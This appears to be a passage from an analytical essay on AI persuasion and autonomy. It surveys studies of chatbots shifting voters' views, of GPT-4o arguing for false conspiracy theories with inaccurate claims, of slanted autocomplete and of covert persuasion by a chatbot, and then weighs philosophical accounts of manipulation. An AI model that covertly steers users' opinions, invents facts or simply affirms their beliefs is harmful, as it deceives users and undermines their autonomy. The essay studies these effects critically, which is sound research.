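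*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, reports that support for the candidate the model argued for rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect remained a month later, compared with 36% to 42% in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Policy arguments worked better than arguments about a candidate's personality.

The model had more effect on voters who opposed its candidate than on those who already supported the candidate. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025), and opposing voters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten points before those countries' 2025 elections. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, said that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States reported changing how they intended to vote (News Central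 TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*).

Opinions shifted most, by more than ten points, in an experiment with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters had probably heard far fewer arguments about psychedelics than about Trump. This fits earlier research, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, showing that information about less familiar candidates is more persuasive.

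The models were given the same instruction to be truthful whichever side they argued for, and most of their claims were accurate. But in every country, every model made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest this is because the models contain more information that supports one side than the other.

### Correcting and promoting conspiracy theories

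An assistant can also use its persuasive ability to correct false beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo talk to people who believed a conspiracy theory and respond with evidence to the specific reasons they gave. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review that found an average fall in belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of such conversations.

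These results did not show whether the evidence persuaded people because it was true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told GPT-4o to argue either for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale of 0 to 100, in three of the experiments, each with different participants.

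| Version of GPT-4o | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction about accuracy, GPT-4o was on average no better at correcting conspiracy theories than at promoting them, and OpenAI's safeguards made hardly any difference. With the instruction, it became about two thirds less effective at promoting the theories but could still correct them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them, which shows that safeguards can be stronger than GPT-4o's were.

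This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that inventing facts did not help persuade people. The subject matter probably explains the difference. An advocate can find plenty of true facts for either side of a dispute about rent control, so lying adds little, but there are few good true arguments that the government controls people with aircraft trails. A rule against false claims should therefore protect people much better from factual errors than from one-sided political advocacy, though even on conspiracy theories the protection was only partial.

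Participants thought the model that promoted the theory gave them more new information, argued better and was more collaborative than the one that corrected them. They were already half inclined to believe the theory, so this may be another case of people preferring an assistant that agrees with them.

Some results suggested that truth still helps a persuader. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In another part of the research, arguments against a theory greatly improved the mock social media posts that people wrote about it, while arguments for it had little effect. The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. After a further conversation that corrected the model's false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.

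### Slanted suggestions while writing

A writing assistant can change people's views without arguing with them, just by suggesting text. In 2023, a team led by Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant suggested text favouring one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to hold that opinion afterwards (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*).

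*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) extended this research to subjects such as the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026. In two experiments with 2,582 people, participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's side, and most participants were unaware of the slant. According to a Particle.news summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale and appeared even in people who did not accept the suggested text. If so, the act of writing down an opinion can't fully explain the shift.

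Telling participants that the autocomplete was biased, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its effect on their opinions (Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*). Warnings work much better for conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model told to change their minds. A short warning that language models can be set up to persuade, and may present information selectively, cut the change in opinion by 48%. Also telling participants which side the model would take made no significant further difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion.

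People may find it easier to resist an opponent who makes a case than autocomplete suggestions that look like help with typing. No experiment has compared the two directly, and the warnings differed in wording and timing.

Distrust can also make an honest assistant less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct misconceptions about economics without inventing evidence. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A campaign may therefore try to discredit an assistant that it can't refute.

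### Would this work in an election?

Most of these studies paid people to take part in a conversation that they might never have started themselves. Participants in the candidate experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. An election campaign has to find willing listeners, and its effect on the electorate depends on how many it finds:

average effect on voters = share who have the conversation × change in each × share of the change that lasts

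Suppose a campaign persuades 5% of voters to talk to its bot a month before the election. If each moves by 3 points on a 100-point scale and a third of that shift lasts until election day, the electorate moves by an average of 0.05 × 3 × ⅓, or 0.05 points. A rival campaign's bot could cancel even that, though the experiments on candidates did not test competing bots. The corrections of conspiracy theories suggest that a second conversation can undo the first.

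A company with millions of users already has an audience, and could slip arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez and colleagues tested this in the months before the 2026 US midterm elections. They built a chatbot on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three states. After a month of ordinary use, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

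| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a hypothetical ballot measure | 1 percentage point (not statistically significant) | 21 percentage points |

This was partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. The mentions were also weak. People who received at least one argument about basic income shifted their views by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, and those who received more shifted no further than those who received fewer. In a typical conversation where basic income came up, the sentences about it totalled about 54 words, compared with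 212 in the open one.

The tenfold gap partly reflects timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but many of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. The effect of the open conversation would presumably also have faded with time. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the effect of hidden persuasion was about 0.10 standard deviations, though this comparison was not planned in advance and may not be causal.

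Participants who used the modified chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it, although their actual use did not measurably fall. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably lose more users.

This is the best evidence so far against the fear that a company could secretly change an electorate's views with a few lines of instructions. It concerns one issue that few Americans feel strongly about, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also choose slanted sources for the chatbot's answers or retrain the model to persuade, which was one of the more powerful methods in the British experiments.

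During the midterm campaign, some candidates experimented with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters (CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026)). Voters also used assistants on their own to research the ballot and even to decide whom to support (NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026)). In an Anthropic analysis cited by Velez and colleagues, only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

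People who ask a chatbot for a recommendation are already giving it the willing attention that campaigns struggle to get. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported the day before the election that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. Nobody has yet measured how many votes this changed.

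## When does influence on belief take away a person's autonomy?

Experiments on persuasion measure how far people's opinions move, but a ten-point shift can come from a good argument or from a trick. Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own beliefs and values. Everyone's values come partly from parents, friends and books, so it is hard to say which influences leave a person in control. Philosophers generally agree that brainwashing and addiction take away that control, but they disagree about why, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002).

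Carla, an invented user, starts out watching an exercise video once or twice a week. Her feed ranks videos by how long she is likely to watch, and she watches longest when people show how they transformed their bodies. Over a year, the feed shows her more and more of these videos. She now trains for two hours a day, weighs her meals and has given up her choir. Nobody lied to her. When a friend asks whether she would like her old life back, she says no. She says she has never been so disciplined and is glad to be someone who cares about fitness.

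As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, the change that Carla now welcomes might have appalled her earlier self. The formal models could not determine which self should judge the change, but theories of autonomy offer several ways to decide.

### Does it matter that she approves?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes is not governing himself when he lights one. Carla wants to train and wants to be moved by that desire, so on Frankfurt's account she is autonomous.

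The account works well for people who keep scrolling at one in the morning while wishing they could stop. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes an experiment that let people set phone limits they could not easily override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. A platform that treats every minute of viewing as a sign of what people want would have misread these users.

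Carla has no such conflict, but the feed may have produced her approval along with her desire. Its videos portray people who love training as admirable and those who don't as pitiable. On Frankfurt's account, the origin of a second-order desire makes no difference, and even a contented addict can be autonomous. Carla could therefore meet his condition even if the feed had changed both her desire to train and her approval of that desire. Frankfurt later put more weight on being satisfied with one's motives, meaning feeling no restlessness or resistance. That makes the problem worse, because a feed that never shows Carla a choir removes something that might make her restless.

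Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar theory, tried to close this gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, in 1976 he excluded cases where other people's influence is so decisive that we are not prepared to call the result the person's own choice. But this doesn't help with Carla, because we are trying to work out whether her choice is her own. Dworkin's later version is more useful because it requires the ability to change one's preferences after reflection and to act on the result. Suppose a physiotherapist tells Carla to rest her knee for six weeks. If she agrees with the advice but finds herself back at the gym the next morning, she lacks that ability, however much she approves of her life in general.

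Other philosophers hold that an autonomous person must respond to the reasons that actually exist, not only to those that fit her present desires. If Carla cannot see any reason to miss a session for her sister's wedding, she fails this condition even if she is content. But somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason, and by ordinary standards an Olympic swimmer might fail too. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, add that such theories may struggle to draw a non-arbitrary line between causes that defeat autonomy and ordinary influences.

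### Does it matter how the desire arose?

John Christman judges whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire by how the desire developed. His first condition, which Mele (2020) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that the person did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Christman also requires her reflection to be at least minimally rational.

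To apply this to Carla, we can imagine showing her a record of the year. She learns that the feed tried dozens of subjects, that she watched the transformation videos longest on evenings when she felt bad about her weight, and that the feed began showing her more of them on those evenings. If she would have switched the feed off on learning this, her desire to train is not autonomous, even though she now endorses it. Frankfurt's account misses what many people would find troubling about the case, and this one captures it.

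But the answer depends on when she reads the record. She might have been horrified in the first month but grateful a year later, and her gratitude would itself be a result of the process she is judging. It is also hard to know what would have happened if she had paid attention at the time, because knowing that every pause counted would have changed how she paused.

A person can also object to how they acquired a desire and still reasonably keep it. Some pianists hate the way their teachers drilled them but love to play. If Carla objects to the feed's methods, thinks hard about her life and decides to go on training, it would be odd to insist that the desire isn't hers. One response is to ignore where the desire came from and look at whether she has since examined it and decided that it is worth keeping. That test may be too demanding, since people seem to have many desires they have never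 examined in this way.

### Self-trust and real alternatives

Feminist philosophers developed accounts of "relational autonomy". The term may mean only that autonomy does not require self-sufficiency, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. On several of these accounts, people need self-respect and trust in their own judgement to form their own point of view, and the way others treat them can prevent this.

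Carla's case then depends on facts that the other theories leave out. If the videos have taught her to be ashamed of her body, and she no longer trusts herself to know when she is tired without checking an app, she has lost some autonomy. But she may have gained some, even with the same hours of training, if the gym has given her friends and a sense that she can do difficult things.

However, a confident fanatic has plenty of self-trust. Relational theorists also disagree about people who endorse standards that oppress them. Khader (2020) notes that some feminist philosophers think a woman can autonomously endorse the belief that wives should be submissive, while others reject any theory that allows this. They would presumably disagree about Carla too if she had sincerely adopted an oppressive ideal of thinness.

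Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. In one of his examples, a man trapped in a pit has enough to eat and can choose when to sleep, but he has too few meaningful choices to be autonomous. Carla's options are not limited in this way, since the choir still meets every week and would take her back.

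The feed has changed which options she thinks about without removing any. If only the options that come to mind count toward Raz's condition of adequate options, most people with an absorbing hobby would fail it. If the others count too, a system could narrow someone's life a great deal without violating the condition. Raz's requirement of independence may therefore matter more in her case than the number of options.

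| Account | What one would need to know about Carla | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether she wants to have this desire | Ask her |
| Dworkin's later version | Whether she could stop if she thought she should | See what she does when she has a reason to stop, such as an injury |
| Christman | Whether she would have objected to how the desire developed | Show her the process |
| Relational | Whether she respects herself and trusts her own judgement | Talk to her and to people close to her |
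| Raz | What else she could realistically do, and whether anyone manipulated her | Examine her circumstances and the feed's design |

A platform's records of clicks and viewing time would answer almost none of these questions.

### What makes influence manipulative?

A company can wrong someone without taking away her autonomy. Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish being autonomous from having a right to be treated as autonomous. A misleading advertisement can violate that right even if an experienced user sees through it. Carla might therefore have a complaint against the platform even if her love of training is now her own.

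Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities. Brown recounts their discussion of a leaked Facebook strategy document about detecting when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". A company could use such information to target people with advertising when they feel insecure. By this definition, the feed manipulates Carla if, without her realising, it exploits the evenings when she dislikes her body.

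Hiddenness can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose the app told Carla, "You watch these videos for longer when you feel bad about yourself." The influence would no longer be secret, but it might work just as well. In the autocomplete experiments, warning people about the slanted suggestions did not reduce their effect. A defender of the definition could reply that an influence is still hidden if people know about it in general but don't notice it as it happens. By that standard, background music in a café is hidden too, because customers seldom notice it affecting them.

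Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is a kind of carelessness and need not be hidden. On his view, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals reasons for it. A doctor who shows a patient an X-ray chooses that method because it reveals a reason for treatment. A formula that ranks exercise videos only by viewing time doesn't measure whether a video gives the viewer a good reason to train.

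Klenk's account also explains how true statements can manipulate. The reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments scored replies only by how far they would shift opinion, so it selected accurate facts for their effect rather than their importance to the question. The drawback is that almost everything an engagement-based feed shows, including a video of a cat, might count as manipulation. This may be acceptable if most manipulation is trivial and its seriousness depends on what it changes in a person's life. But calling something manipulation is not enough to show that it seriously wronged anyone.

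A nudge, in the sense made popular by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, changes what people do without removing any of their options. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges its customers, and they all see the same shelf. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the term "hypernudge" for systems that continually rearrange the choices in front of each person in response to what that person has just done. Yeung drew attention to how powerful hypernudging can become, and argued that asking users to consent to a privacy notice does not make it legitimate.

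Carla's feed and a navigation app that sends a driver around an accident are both hypernudges. The driver, however, chose the destination and can tell whether the app is helping to reach it. Carla never chose to organise her life around fitness, and the platform's objective was to keep her watching.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Perhaps nobody at the platform wanted Carla to become obsessed. The engineers wanted people to watch more videos, and the software has no intentions regarding her body. If manipulation requires an intention to exploit someone, it may seem that nobody manipulated her.

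Philosophers disagree about how much mental life an agent needs. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, describe an argument by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders that an artificial system can be an agent because of what it causes, without mental states like a person's. Similarly, biologists say that some orchids deceive male bees by resembling females, without supposing that the flowers intend anything. The resemblance evolved because flowers that fooled bees reproduced more. In the same way, training can preserve a ranking rule because the rule exploits a weakness in users, whether or not anyone planned that.

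Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition of user tampering also doesn't require intentions. If Carla's feed shows her transformation videos because they will change her tastes and make her watch more next month, it is tampering with her preferences. A feed that scores each video only by how long she will watch that video isn't tampering, although it may have the same effect on her. Klenk's idea of carelessness seems to cover both feeds, if an objective or its designers can supply the necessary aim.

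However, calling the software a manipulator could excuse the people behind it too easily. No one is to blame for what an orchid does, but a platform has managers who choose its objective and can change it. If they learn that the feed makes unhappy users more obsessive and leave it alone, they are at least reckless. We need to know what the managers knew and intended to decide how far they are to blame, but not to decide whether the feed bypassed Carla's judgement.

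### Must someone always steer?

The platform might reply that it has to show the videos in some order, and that any order will influence people. Cass Sunstein defended a general version of this argument in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), which Koralus quotes at length in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025). Sunstein writes that "both choice architecture and nudges are inevitable", where choice architecture means the setting in which people choose.

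A firm that offers its employees a pension can enrol everyone and let them opt out, or enrol nobody and let them opt in. Either default influences how many employees join, because many never fill in the form. The firm could instead make everyone decide, but that forces a choice on people who may not want to make one, and the wording of the question can still favour an answer. Sunstein argues that if influence is unavoidable, it makes no sense to object to nudging in general, only to particular nudges, such as those that serve illegitimate ends, manipulate people or lack transparency.

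Koralus replies that the argument exaggerates how easily people's choices change. Many choices stay much the same however the options are worded, some framing effects shrink with experience, and one analysis, after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results, found no evidence that nudges work.

Koralus also argues that people can make choices in settings nobody designed, just as many old cities grew street by street with no overall plan. Sunstein uses "choice architecture" so broadly that it includes a sunny day and a romantic moon, which makes such architecture inevitable only by definition. Sunstein also doubts that the distinction between acting and failing to act is coherent. Koralus answers that a liberal government needs the distinction because there are many things it has no right to stop.

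The most original part of Koralus's reply is about learning. Markets and science improve because many people try different things and respond to the results. A default pension may suit most workers today, but workers who never have to think about pensions may be less able to adapt when conditions change. Koralus therefore thinks we should ask both whether a default is good for people now and how it affects their ability to notice when it stops being good.

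AI makes this concern more serious because it can influence far more decisions and tailor its influence to each person. Sunstein sees tailoring as an advantage. For example, warning labels on sugary drinks have little effect on people with poor self-control and annoy people who don't need them, so it might be better to show each person something different. Koralus objects that people who receive different nudges have no shared experience to discuss or protest, which also matters for collective self-rule.

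The point about unplanned cities is weak when applied to a feed, because a company designs the ranking. Sunstein is right that the platform must choose some order, and even chronological order favours accounts that post often. But the need to choose doesn't justify the choice it made, and a personalised ranking that nobody outside the company can inspect would have trouble meeting Sunstein's demand for transparency.

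### An assistant that asks questions

Koralus argues that people who refuse help from AI may be overwhelmed by the number of decisions in modern life and lose agency, the ability to act effectively. But if they let AI steer them, they may lose autonomy. To avoid both losses, Koralus proposes an assistant that helps users examine their own judgements without pushing them towards a conclusion.

The idea rests on what Koralus calls "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it after considering an appropriate range of further questions. A change of view is the person's own if it came from questions that helped her reach this state, no matter who asked them.

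One example is a standard puzzle about knowledge. Suppose you think that knowledge is a true belief with a good justification. Someone then asks whether a person knows the time if they read it from a stopped watch that happens to be right. Most people conclude that the person doesn't, and so they revise their definition. The question came from someone else, but they reached the answer by their own standards.

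In a second example, a nudge does the opposite. A customer in a hurry plans to order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would make the same choice after thinking about it for an hour. Then the delivery app shows the most popular dish in the area, and the customer orders that instead for fear of missing out. The app has replaced a choice the customer would endorse on reflection with one they wouldn't, even though it hasn't removed any options.

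Koralus compares the ideal assistant to a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions but lets them reach a different answer from the tutor's. Such an assistant might ask Carla how she would live if an injury kept her from training for a year, or what she misses about the choir. If she thinks about these questions and still wants her present life, that choice is her own, even though the feed led her to it. This test is more demanding than Frankfurt's condition, because she must still approve of her life after considering questions that the videos never raised.

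But questions can steer people too. Asking Carla "Do you really want to throw away everything you've achieved?" would probably keep her at the gym. Koralus accepts that a manipulator can look like a philosopher and therefore requires the assistant itself to seek the truth, though users would have difficulty checking that it does.

It is also unclear who should choose the questions. Koralus wants communities of truth-seekers to develop them and users to decide which communities to draw on. Carla might choose a fitness forum where the serious questions are about protein. Her views could be stable against all the questions raised there even if she never considered whether to train less. Koralus says the range of questions should generally be wide, but someone would have to widen it for her, which brings back some of the paternalism the design is meant to avoid.

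Users may not want such an assistant either. Naveed and Fain found that people were less satisfied with a version of an assistant that put accuracy before agreement, and a tutor's questions could be just as unwelcome. Koralus proposes strong privacy, user ownership and a market of competing assistants, but competition could favor assistants that agree with users over those that question them.

The paper doesn't test the design. Koralus cites the conversations in which an assistant reduced belief in conspiracy theories as an early sign that it is feasible. But that assistant was instructed to argue for a set conclusion, which is closer to persuasion than to tutoring. Costello and colleagues later found that GPT-4o could promote conspiracy theories about as well as it could correct them, so a lasting change of mind doesn't by itself show that the conversation respected someone's autonomy.

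### Can a feed help people understand themselves?

Brown argues that recommender systems both harm and help authenticity. For Brown, authenticity requires people to act on desires they endorse, as Frankfurt held, and also to understand themselves.

Ranking by behaviour harms the first of these. Suppose someone stops at a video for twelve seconds. They may have enjoyed it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, hated it, or looked away to talk to their spouse. The platform records twelve seconds in each case and is likely to show more of the same. A system that relies on such signals can't distinguish the desires people endorse from those they wish they didn't have.

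A feed can also show people something about themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House noticed that Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and that Spotify had suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". This helped her realise that she was bisexual. The philosopher Casey Doyle has argued that people who let an algorithm tell them what they feel give up their authority over their own minds. Brown replies that the recommendations led House to ask a question about herself, which she answered herself rather than simply accepting a verdict.

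The same process can mislead people who don't know why they are seeing something. In one of Brown's invented cases, a system shows Farah, a progressive Muslim, many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, mainly because of where she lives. Unaware of this, she concludes that she still behaves like a conservative, and she limits contact with her relatives. Carla could make a similar mistake if she took a feed full of exercise videos as proof that fitness had always been her true passion.

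Brown therefore wants platforms to explain what they mean by "people like you" and to give users more control. These aims can conflict. If House had controlled every recommendation, she would probably never have asked for the playlist that made her think. Brown suggests that a system could point out a pattern and ask whether the user wants more of it. Such a system would resemble Koralus's tutor.

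### Signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues tried to measure these problems in real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. For example, an assistant might mislead someone about whether a forest contains endangered species, pressure them into caring less about the forest, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express their position.

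Because transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, the researchers mainly rated the potential for each kind of distortion:

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant supports a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks it to decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to it |
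| Actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest. The most common severe problem was potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

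The rate varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development. Software made up around 40% of all conversations, which lowers the overall rate. Carla's conversations about food and exercise would probably fall in one of the riskier groups.

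Users usually took an active part. In conversations that could distort beliefs, the assistant tended to agree with what the user already suspected, and the user built on its agreement. The assistant seldom invented facts. In conversations that could distort actions, people often asked for complete messages to send to partners or relatives and appeared to use them unchanged.

The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case of distorted value judgements.

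That last result is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The method depends largely on users expressing regret or resentment in the same conversation, and a person whose values have changed may have nothing to regret. Carla, for example, would thank an assistant that had led her to her present life. The method is therefore least able to detect the kind of influence that is hardest for Frankfurt's theory to explain.

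Users' ratings have the same limitation. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, approval was higher than usual both where there was potential for distortion and where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell well below average only where there were signs that value judgements or actions had actually become distorted, probably because those signs often included regret.

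To see whether training would discourage disempowering replies, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited them and generated 32 replies to each. They used one of Anthropic's standard preference models to pick the best reply to each prompt. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the full set. On these artificial prompts, at least, training on the model's scores would neither fix the problem nor make it much worse.

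The main figures have other limits. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they couldn't tell whether a user later asked a friend or ignored the advice. Someone who asks for a finished message may already have thought carefully about what to say. Deferring to an expert can also be sensible, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. The model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale an error of one level can turn "moderate" into "severe". The study covers only Anthropic's assistant, and two of its four authors, including the lead author, work at Anthropic.

 

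### Is feeling capable the same as being autonomous?

People who use assistants every day often describe feeling empowered. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 51 daily users in New York, Berlin and Singapore in spring and summer 2025. Participants recorded video diaries, and the researchers interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices.

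Participants most commonly reported feeling better able to shape their lives, describing gains in completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions and dealing with other people. Fewer felt better able to deal with institutions, although one father said he could now judge whether the specialists treating his autistic son were any good.

These gains often mattered more to them than errors. A business owner, whom the researchers call Rhonda, relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. The chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to do the work herself. She kept using it, partly because she believed it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

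Carla feels more capable than ever, but that is poor evidence of autonomy. Agency is people's ability to achieve their aims, while autonomy depends on whether those aims are their own. Yun and colleagues separate the two, and Koralus writes that "agency without autonomy is empty".

Still, some of these reports are relevant to autonomy. On relational accounts, autonomy requires confidence in one's own judgement. By that standard, a participant called Lila became less autonomous, since she came to believe that whatever ChatGPT wrote was much better than anything she could write. On Raz's account, leaving a cult matters to autonomy because it gives someone more real options. Unlike a general feeling of power, these are facts about people's lives that a researcher could check.

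Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory or may weaken people's abilities later. One participant had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. The researchers chose people who already used AI daily, which left out anyone who had tried it and given up. Google funded the research.

The two studies may partly describe the same behaviour. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for distortion when users were vulnerable, attached to the assistant or dependent on it. In the ethnography, people with unstable lives gained the most. One of them, Angela, had lost a parent and called her chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister". Transcripts of her conversations might look worrying, but she credits the chatbot with helping her leave her partner and improve her health. Neither study provides enough evidence to tell whether she is right, because Sharma and colleagues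 did not see the rest of users' lives and the ethnography had no independent check on what people said.

A more direct approach is to show people how a system has been influencing them and ask whether they object, much as Christman's account suggests. Yun and colleagues did something like this with 22 adults who chatted for a month with a companion called Day. Day used conversational strategies that participants didn't know about, such as pressing for more detail or changing the subject. When the researchers revealed these strategies, some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted and felt that someone had been manipulating them. The experiment concerned control of a conversation and did not test whether anyone's values had changed, but researchers could use the same method with people like Carla.

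## What do these objectives mean for democratic self-government?

Carla could regain full control of her own life and still live under laws she had no part in making. For a people to govern itself, its members must also be able to decide things together, and philosophers disagree about what that requires.

Some thinkers value democracy because many people judging together can reach better decisions than a few. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet offered a mathematical reason to trust large groups. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people discover their mistakes by hearing opinions they reject, and that even a true belief becomes a "dead dogma" if nobody challenges it. On this view, a badly chosen objective does harm if it leads many people into the same mistake or hides the disagreement that would expose it.

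Jürgen Habermas argues that laws are legitimate only if the people who must obey them could agree to them in an open and informed discussion, where the better argument wins. An objective that rewards insults over reasons damages that discussion even if voters still choose sensible policies.

Philosophers in the republican tradition of political thought, such as Philip Pettit, define freedom as the absence of a master. A slave whose owner never gives an order is still unfree, because the owner could give one at any time. By the same reasoning, a company that can quietly change what millions of people read has too much power even if it uses that power well. A better objective would not solve this problem unless the public could hold someone accountable for that objective.

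### How a reliable assistant can make a majority worse

Condorcet proved that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters' errors are independent, then larger groups are more likely to reach the right decision. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches certainty (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021).

Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question that has a right answer, such as whether a new tax would raise more than it costs to collect. Each is right with probability 0.55. If C(1001, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right, then:

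P(majority is right) = sum of C(1001, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(1001 − k) for k from 501 to 1,001 ≈ 0.999

On average about 551 people vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority would be wrong only if the number of correct votes fell more than three standard deviations below the average.

Now suppose 300 of these people start copying one assistant that is right 80% of the time. Their accuracy rises from 55% to 80%, which raises the average across all voters to 62.5%. But the 300 now vote as a bloc. When the assistant is right, a correct majority needs only 201 correct votes from the other 701 people and is practically certain to get them. When the assistant is wrong, a correct majority needs 501 correct votes from those 701 people, who cast only 386 on average. The majority therefore almost always matches the assistant, and is right about 80% of the time.

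| People who copy the assistant | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 50 | 98.6% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 80% |
| 300 | 80% |

If each of the 300 had consulted a different source, equally accurate but with independent errors, the majority would almost never be wrong, because independent errors tend to cancel out while shared errors add up.

Copying the assistant can still help a group that would do badly on its own. If each member of an 11-person committee is right 55% of the time, the majority will be right only 63% of the time, so the members would do better to copy the assistant, which is right 80% of the time. It takes about 70 independent voters with 55% accuracy to match the assistant. Copying also helps people who were already copying a less accurate source. If the 300 had previously followed a newspaper that was right 70% of the time, switching to the assistant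 would raise the majority's chance of being right to 80%.

Checking answers makes a large difference too. If each of the 300 had an independent 50% chance of noticing a wrong answer and voting the other way, the majority would be right 99.7% of the time.

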